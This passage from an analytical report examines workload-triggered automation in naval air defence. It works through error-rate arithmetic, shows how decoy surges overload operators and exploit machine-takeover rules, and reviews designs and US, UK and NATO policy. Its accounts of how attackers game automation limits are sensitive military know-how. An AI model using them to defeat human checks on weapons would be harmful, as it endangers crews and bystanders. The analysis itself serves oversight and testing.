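An operator may catch decoys that a classifier misses, which is a reason to keep both. A classifier that misjudges one decoy will probably misjudge every copy of it. An operator may become suspicious after the first copy turns out to be empty, and a second operator may notice something the first missed. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which teams of people and machines gained most on complex, uncertain tasks where the two make different kinds of mistake. Adding a person will not help much if both rely on the same false radar echo, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

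A person is probably better at recognising a new kind of deception when there is time and a second source of information. A workload surge reduces the time and may also make the second source harder to reach.

### How the mix of inputs changes the number of errors

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on deception, even if the machine itself does not change. Suppose that 20 inputs a minute need judging, where an input is any one object or report. The machine misjudges 2 percent of ordinary inputs and 40 percent of deceptive ones. If 1 percent of the inputs are deceptive, the machine makes this many errors a minute:

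19.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48

If 20 percent are deceptive, the figure is four times as high:

16 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.40 = 1.92

A navy that tested the machine in the first setting would find it right almost 98 percent of the time. In the second setting, it is right about 90 percent of the time, and most of its errors are on the inputs that matter most.

Now add a person who can make six careful checks a minute and who misjudges 2 percent of ordinary inputs and 10 percent of deceptive ones. The person and the machine are equally good on ordinary inputs, so the person only helps by checking deceptive ones. Each deceptive input that goes to the person saves 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.3 errors on average:

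errors a minute = 1.92 − 0.3 × (deceptive inputs that the person checks)

| What the person checks | Deceptive inputs among the six | Errors a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (machine alone) | – | 1.92 |
| Six ordinary inputs | 0 | 1.92 |
| Six inputs chosen at random | 1.2 on average | 1.56 |
| Half of the deceptive inputs and four others | 2 | 1.32 |
| All the deceptive inputs and two others | 4 | 0.72 |

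A person who handles only ordinary inputs adds nothing, however hard they work. Even random checks are better than a rule that sends the person only inputs that look normal and are normal. The benefit of keeping a human therefore depends more on which inputs reach them than on how many.

The jump in the deceptive share from 1 to 20 percent assumes that deception is rare until a surge begins. In Ukraine the change was much smaller. With the same error rates and 20 inputs a minute, a rise from 37 to 44 percent would raise the machine's errors only from 3.2 to 3.7 a minute. Where decoys are always common, the machine is inaccurate on quiet nights too, and a surge adds errors mainly by adding inputs.

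The example also counts every error equally. In air defence, firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor, while firing at an airliner or missing a missile can kill people. A designer would need to weight each kind of error by its consequences before using such a calculation to choose between arrangements.

### What an overloaded person would catch

The comparison so far gives the person enough time to be careful. Huang and Zhu modelled what happens without it. Their mathematical analysis covers an analyst who tries to look at everything, and so turns to each new alert as it arrives. The chance of finishing a check is then the chance that no new alert arrives before it is complete. If alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate, this is:

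chance of finishing = e^(−arrival rate × time needed for the check)

In Huang and Zhu's simulation, feints arrive every 15 seconds on average, and a low-priority alert from a real attack takes about 15 seconds to inspect. The arrival rate multiplied by the inspection time is then 1, and the analyst finishes 37 percent of the checks. If alerts arrive twice as often, or each check takes twice as long, the product is 2 and the share falls to 14 percent. An attacker can therefore have the same effect by triggering more alerts or by making them harder to judge. Huang and Zhu call this the Product Principle of Attention.

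The assumption about the analyst is pessimistic. A sensible analyst would finish some checks before starting others and, at 15 seconds each, could complete four a minute however many alerts arrived. The rest would go unchecked, as many alerts already do even when nobody is flooding the analysts on purpose. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67 percent of them.

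In the example with 20 inputs a minute, an operator who has no automation has two options. One is to hurry through all 20 at 3 seconds each. Suppose that hurrying raises the operator's error rate to 8 percent on ordinary inputs and 30 percent on deceptive ones, which is still better than the machine's 40 percent. With 20 percent of the inputs deceptive, the operator makes 16 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.30 = 2.48 errors a minute, against 1.92 for the machine. The operator loses overall because most inputs are ordinary. The hurried person does better only when the share of deceptive inputs exceeds:

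(0.08 − 0.02) ÷ [(0.08 − 0.02) + (0.40 − 0.30)] = 37.5 percent

The operator could instead check six inputs carefully and leave 14 unjudged. If those six are chosen at random, about 2.8 of the 4 deceptive inputs go unexamined. If each of those counts as an error, and the unexamined ordinary inputs cause none, the total is about 3 errors a minute.

With these figures, an overloaded person would do worse than the machine at moderate levels of deception and better when deception is very common. If the machine misjudged 70 percent of deceptive inputs instead of 40, the person would do better once about 13 percent of inputs were deceptive. The answer depends on error rates under load, which nobody has published for a naval or air defence crew. A trial could measure them by giving crews and software the same scripted surges, with and without decoys.

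### Attention freed for doubtful inputs

Defenders of adaptive automation can reply that takeover is meant to prevent this overload by having the machine judge the routine inputs, so that the person has time to examine the doubtful ones properly. In the example, when the person makes six careful checks that include half of the deceptive inputs, errors fall to 1.32 a minute, compared with 1.92 for the machine alone and 2.48 for the hurried person alone. On this view, the person most needs the machine's help during a surge, and refusing it because an enemy caused the surge would leave the person overloaded, as the enemy intended.

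Huang and Zhu's results partly support the reply. Their system uses learning software to make some alerts less noticeable, so that the analyst can finish checking others. In simulations it reduced the risk from attacks by as much as 20 percent compared with showing every alert. This can work because an analyst who is shown fewer alerts finishes more of the checks. Under their model, when an average of two alerts arrive in the time one check takes, an analyst who sees every alert completes checks on 14 percent of them. If the software hides two alerts after each one it shows, the share of all alerts that get a complete check rises to 23 percent. If it hides four, the share falls back to 19 percent, because too few alerts reach the analyst. Huang and Zhu likewise found that beyond a certain point, each further hidden alert adds to the risk.

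Hidden alerts stay in a queue for later review. In a takeover, the ship acts on the automation's decision before anyone reviews it, and during a missile attack there may be no chance to review it later.

The figure of 1.32 also assumes that the deceptive inputs sent to the person are a fair sample of all the deceptive ones. In practice the machine would probably send the inputs it is least confident about. It misjudges an average of 1.6 of the four deceptive inputs a minute. If it is least confident about those, the two it sends to the person include all of them, and the total falls to 0.52 errors a minute. If it is confident about the ones it gets wrong, it sends the person two that it would have judged correctly. The machine then still makes all 1.6 of its errors and the person adds 0.52, for a total of 2.12, compared with 1.6 if no person were involved.

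The person receives the same number of deceptive inputs in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the machine becomes less certain when it is being deceived. A poor decoy might confuse a classifier and lower its confidence, whereas a good disguise would leave it confident and wrong.

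## Designs and rules that keep a person on suspicious inputs

A classifier that stays confident when a disguise has fooled it will not refer its mistakes to a person. A design that keeps people on suspicious inputs therefore needs another way to detect those inputs, or a rule that leaves certain judgements with the crew regardless of workload. Researchers have tested parts of several such designs, but not against an opponent.

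### Automating only the routine work

In a partial takeover, the machine does some of the work and the person keeps the doubtful identifications. The argument for this uses a four-stage model: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* recommends a high level of automation for the first two stages but only a moderate level for choosing actions, because decision aids are rarely reliable enough for a higher one.

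Rovira and colleagues found that a faulty aid does more harm when it recommends decisions than when it lists facts, which supports the distinction. Crocoll and Coury found the same in 1990 with an air defence aid that either gave facts about a target's status or recommended an identification. Nobody was trying to fool these aids, however, and a false radar echo would corrupt the facts too.

At sea, a track's height and speed are facts, but calling the track "neutral" is a judgement, even if a designer classifies that step as analysis. A system that automates all analysis therefore also automates identification.

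Partial takeover saves less work than full takeover. In the earlier illustration, 34 tracks need 68 seconds of attention a minute and the ceiling is 48 seconds, so help with radio calls or navigation is not enough, and the machine must also take some tracks. If it takes only the routine ones, and each doubtful track needs 4 seconds a minute, twelve doubtful tracks reach the ceiling. An attacker who can make thirteen objects look odd can therefore overload the operator again.

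Disguised attackers would be among the routine tracks, so the operator should also recheck some of those. Suppose the machine handles 20 tracks and the operator rechecks two a minute without repeats. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the 38 nautical miles around the ship in just under four minutes. The operator can recheck about eight tracks in that time, so the chance of checking the missile's track is 40 percent. At 8 seconds for each unfamiliar track, the rechecks take a third of the operator's 48 seconds each minute.

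### Limits agreed before the mission

The Dutch naval design lets crews limit the machine's authority in advance. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, call these limits working agreements. The users set the lowest and highest level of automation before the mission, so that the machine cannot assume responsibility they did not mean to give it. An agreement might look like this, with illustrative entries and the four Dutch levels (*advice*, *consent*, *veto* and *system*):

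| Class of track | Highest level for identification | Highest level for engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in a civil lane with a matching flight plan | *system* | *advice* |
| Small boat among fishing traffic | *consent* | *advice* |
| Fast, low object closing on the ship | *veto* | *veto*, inside 15 km |

Under this agreement, a crowd of small boats could not raise the automation level for identifying them above *consent*, however high the workload trigger's reading, so the crew's own labels would stand.

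Rules that set the machine's authority by a track's class can be exploited because the class is itself a judgement. An attacker who keeps to a civil lane and copies an airliner's signals is put in the class that gives the machine the most authority. Limits tied to distance, speed or confirmation by a second sensor would be harder to exploit, since an aircraft can imitate a flight plan more easily than it can hide its distance.

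Limits on what the machine may judge still apply when the crew badly needs help, so the tracks it may not judge have to wait for a person. The crew could relax the limits during the surge, but that takes attention and gives the enemy a chance to have suspicious tracks judged without a person, which the limits were meant to prevent.

van Tuijn and colleagues include a similar idea in their design for uncrewed naval boats. Before a mission, the crew chooses which actions the machine may carry out alone and which need approval, and can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission. But the design counts an action as human-approved if the operator approves it or if a visible countdown expires. An operator too busy to notice the countdown has therefore approved the action. A lock protects the person's judgement only if silence means no.

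These limits have had little testing. The Dutch simulator trial compared adaptive help with no help, so it does not show what the working agreements contributed. Van Tuijn and colleagues showed their first two interfaces to two naval experts, using a scenario that rose from low urgency to an acute threat. They then showed a revised interface to two more experts. The experts preferred different levels of automation for different steps of a decision. The researchers describe the approval design as a concept and warn that changing modes may confuse operators about who is in control.

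### Using disagreement as a warning

The Dutch design treats disagreements between operator and machine as a sign of overload. A designer could reverse that rule, so that when the two disagree about a track, it stays with a person and gets a second look.

Suppose, as in the earlier error-rate example, that the machine misjudges 40 percent of deceptive inputs and a careful person 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 42 percent of deceptive inputs:

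0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42

Both are wrong, with no warning, on 4 percent of deceptive inputs. They disagree on about 4 percent of ordinary inputs, where each errs 2 percent of the time, and are about ten times as likely to disagree on a deceptive one.

Disagreement between the person and the machine is a weaker warning if the same false echo fools both. If the person errs only on inputs that also fool the machine, the two disagree on 30 percent of deceptive inputs and are both wrong on 10 percent.

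The larger problem is that the operator has to judge an input before the method can detect a disagreement with the machine. If 20 inputs arrive each minute and the operator can check six, the method gives no warnings about the other 14, so it saves no work during a surge. The display would also have to hide the machine's label until the operator had decided, since Crocoll and Coury's results suggest that people rely on a recommendation once they see it. The Dutch researchers have measured disagreements only as a sign of workload, so the reversed rule is untested.

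### A signal that blocks takeover

Another design adds an anomaly detector, separate from both the classifier and the workload trigger. It might check whether two sensors agree about an object, whether many tracks have suspiciously similar echoes, or whether an input resembles anything in the classifier's test data. The rule for each input is then:

take over if (load is above the threshold) and (no anomaly on this input)

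A detector should block only the suspicious input. If it stopped every automated takeover at the first anomaly, an attacker could use one strange object to deny the crew all help.

Suppose the detector flags 80 percent of deceptive inputs and 5 percent of ordinary ones, and the person's and machine's error rates are unchanged. The table shows what reaches the person.

| Situation | Flagged inputs a minute | Share of flagged inputs that are deceptive |
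|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs a minute, 1% deceptive | 1.2 | 14% |
| 20 inputs a minute, 20% deceptive | 4 | 80% |
| 60 inputs a minute, 20% deceptive | 12 | 80% |

On a quiet day most flags are false, and operators may learn to dismiss them. The design works well in the middle row, where the person can check all four flagged inputs. The machine's errors then fall from 1.92 a minute to about 0.96, provided the detector catches the inputs that fool the classifier as often as it catches the others. In the bottom row there are twice as many flags as one person can check, so six inputs a minute are judged by neither a person nor a machine.

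A designer has to decide in advance what happens to those six. Leaving them labelled "unknown" is reasonable for a distant boat but dangerous for a fast object nearby. Letting the machine judge them after a time limit lifts the block on machine judgment when the most inputs look doubtful.

An enemy could cause this failure with crude decoys that trip the detector, or evade the detector with a good disguise. A detector that uses the same radar data as the classifier is likely to miss the same disguises, so it needs data from another source, such as a camera or a ship elsewhere. Conklin and colleagues' untested submarine system comes close to this design because it estimates exposure to attack separately from workload.

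### Asking first and acting if nobody answers

Pilots in Vogl and colleagues' experiment understood the automation better when they approved each takeover. A designer can keep this benefit by having the machine request approval first and act without it only if the operator doesn't answer in time.

The time the operator has to answer depends on the threat. Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and needs 40 seconds to intercept it. The missile arrives in 100 seconds, so the operator has 60 seconds to answer. If ten such requests arrive together and each takes 10 seconds to judge, the operator answers six and the machine decides the other four. In a surge, this design therefore gives the machine every decision the operator cannot reach in time. An attacker can increase the machine's share by sending more objects, or by making them appear late and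 close.

The order of the requests therefore matters. If the operator sees the doubtful cases first, the machine decides the four clearer ones. If requests appear in order of arrival, early decoys can use up the 60 seconds.

The helicopter associate that Brand and Schulte tested works in a similar way, but nobody tried to mislead it.

### Calling in another person

When workload rises, the system can also call in a colleague. A person then still judges every track the colleague takes, and a fresh observer may notice what the first operator has stopped seeing.

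Bringing in a colleague is slow, however. If the colleague needs two minutes to reach a console and 8 seconds to assess each of ten tracks, all ten are assessed after 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the missile in the earlier example crosses the watch area in under four minutes. Extra staff are better suited to a drone raid that lasts for hours than to a missile attack. The short-range traffic forecast that de Greef and Arciszewski proposed could call the colleague earlier, but only for objects the sensors already detect.

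Checking capacity grows in proportion to the number of people available, so two people can make 12 careful checks a minute, just enough for the flagged inputs in the heaviest case above. Repeated feints could wear out the standby crew, and a large attack may occupy every crew at once. Arciszewski and colleagues note a trend towards fewer people handling more information, so a navy that adopted automation to cut its crews may have nobody to call. The Army's tests of a larger Patriot team also suggest that adding people doesn't always help.

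### What a fair test would need

A simulator trial could compare the designs if it included a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team would need to know what triggers the automation to take over, choose when objects arrive and how they look, and adjust its tactics after each round. Some surges should contain no deception, because a design that helps only against an enemy may do harm on the many busy days without one.

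The machine's errors have to come from a working system, such as a classifier running on simulated sensor data, rather than from an error rate the researchers set.

A trial should present the same surges to an unaided crew, a crew with constant automation, a crew with a workload trigger, and a crew with the trigger and one of the safeguards above. Without the unaided crew, the trial could show that the machine makes mistakes under deception but not whether overloaded people make more. The main measure should be the number of wrong identifications, weighted by their consequences, because workload ratings can stay acceptable while a crew leaves tracks unchecked.

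Such a trial would have to be large. A standard approximation for the number of judgements needed for each design, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, is:

judgements = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average error rate and d is the difference between the two designs' error rates. Detecting a fall from 40 to 25 percent in errors on deceptive inputs takes about 156 judgements for each design if the judgements are independent. But judgements by the same crew tend to be similar. If each crew judges 20 deceptive inputs and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1, each design needs about 450 judgements, or 23 crews. The Dutch trial had eight people. Having every crew try every design would reduce the total number of crews, but they would learn the red team's tricks during the trial.

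The 2026 studies closest to this question, by Vogl and colleagues and by van Tuijn and colleagues, did not include an opponent. Armed forces may have run harder trials without publishing them.

### What the American rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the glossary does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

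Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that select and engage equipment, not people. This exemption applies when they provide local defence for a staffed installation, or a platform with people aboard, against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A ship's Phalanx gun on auto-engage fits this description.

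The exception waives only the senior review. These weapons still need a legal review, trained operators and realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive also lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

The exempt weapons do lose two safeguards. Senior officials do not check that the crew's displays, training and procedures have been shown to allow human judgement. They also do not review the weapon after a major change in the enemy's expected countermeasures, as they would for a weapon they had approved. The military service that owns the weapon must still watch for such changes and retest when needed.

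Workload triggers fit awkwardly into these categories. Software that identifies tracks while an operator chooses what to engage counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which also needs no senior review. If a workload surge could make the same system choose targets and fire, the weapon would have an autonomous mode and would need the review, unless it qualified for the surge exception. The directive requires clear procedures for operators to turn functions on and off, but it has no rule on whether a measurement of the operator may turn them on.

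### Whether the directive has changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. There was no sign of a published replacement by early December, so the 2023 wording appears to remain in force.

Those who want changes disagree about what to change. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire, and that enemies might deliberately cause such incidents to get allies to restrict American bases. That gives an attacker a reason to make friendly aircraft look hostile, as well as to hide its own. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. That could bring some naval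 command systems under the senior review, depending on how much they decide alone. Just Security wants tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the existing categories.

The directive allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the department to give notice of these waivers, in a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. A weapon under the surge exception needs no waiver, so this requirement does not cover it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a later bill that would make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share its safety testing with Congress.

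The Pentagon has been trying to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. A memo of 28 September targets slow safety reviews, among other obstacles, and tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A revised memo of 5 November requires them to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Delay does leave bases exposed. But an official who asks for another round of tests against decoys now has to account for the delay, while the memos, as reported, don't require a record of tests that were skipped. The counter-drone task force will also hold shared hazard assessments and threat intelligence for safety reviews, which could help with deception.

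### British and NATO policy

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI requires human involvement, suited to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, so a working agreement could satisfy the policy even if nobody judged individual tracks during an attack.

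NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI are more general. They call for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not specify how much authority a machine may take when operator workload spikes.

### An exception for the surges at issue

The American exception is sound because a crew that had to approve every shot against a large salvo might die before it finished. Defending a ship against incoming objects also puts fewer bystanders at risk than searching a wide area for targets. Officials know the purpose of such a weapon in advance, which makes it easier to test.

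Yet the exception depends on an operator who can intervene, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A saturation attack makes that difficult. If the weapon engages a new target every 5 seconds and a person needs 10 seconds to judge one, the person can examine at most half of the targets before the weapon fires. The operator can still override the weapon on the other half, but without having had time to judge those targets.

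The exception therefore applies where supervision is weakest, and where an attacker has most reason to mix false objects with real ones. This is a reason to test these weapons more strictly, since slowing down approval of each shot would defeat their purpose. The directive already requires officials to document, before development and before fielding, that a weapon qualifies for the exception. The documents could include evidence that trained operators stopped wrong engagements at the highest rate of attack the weapon is meant to face, with decoys present.
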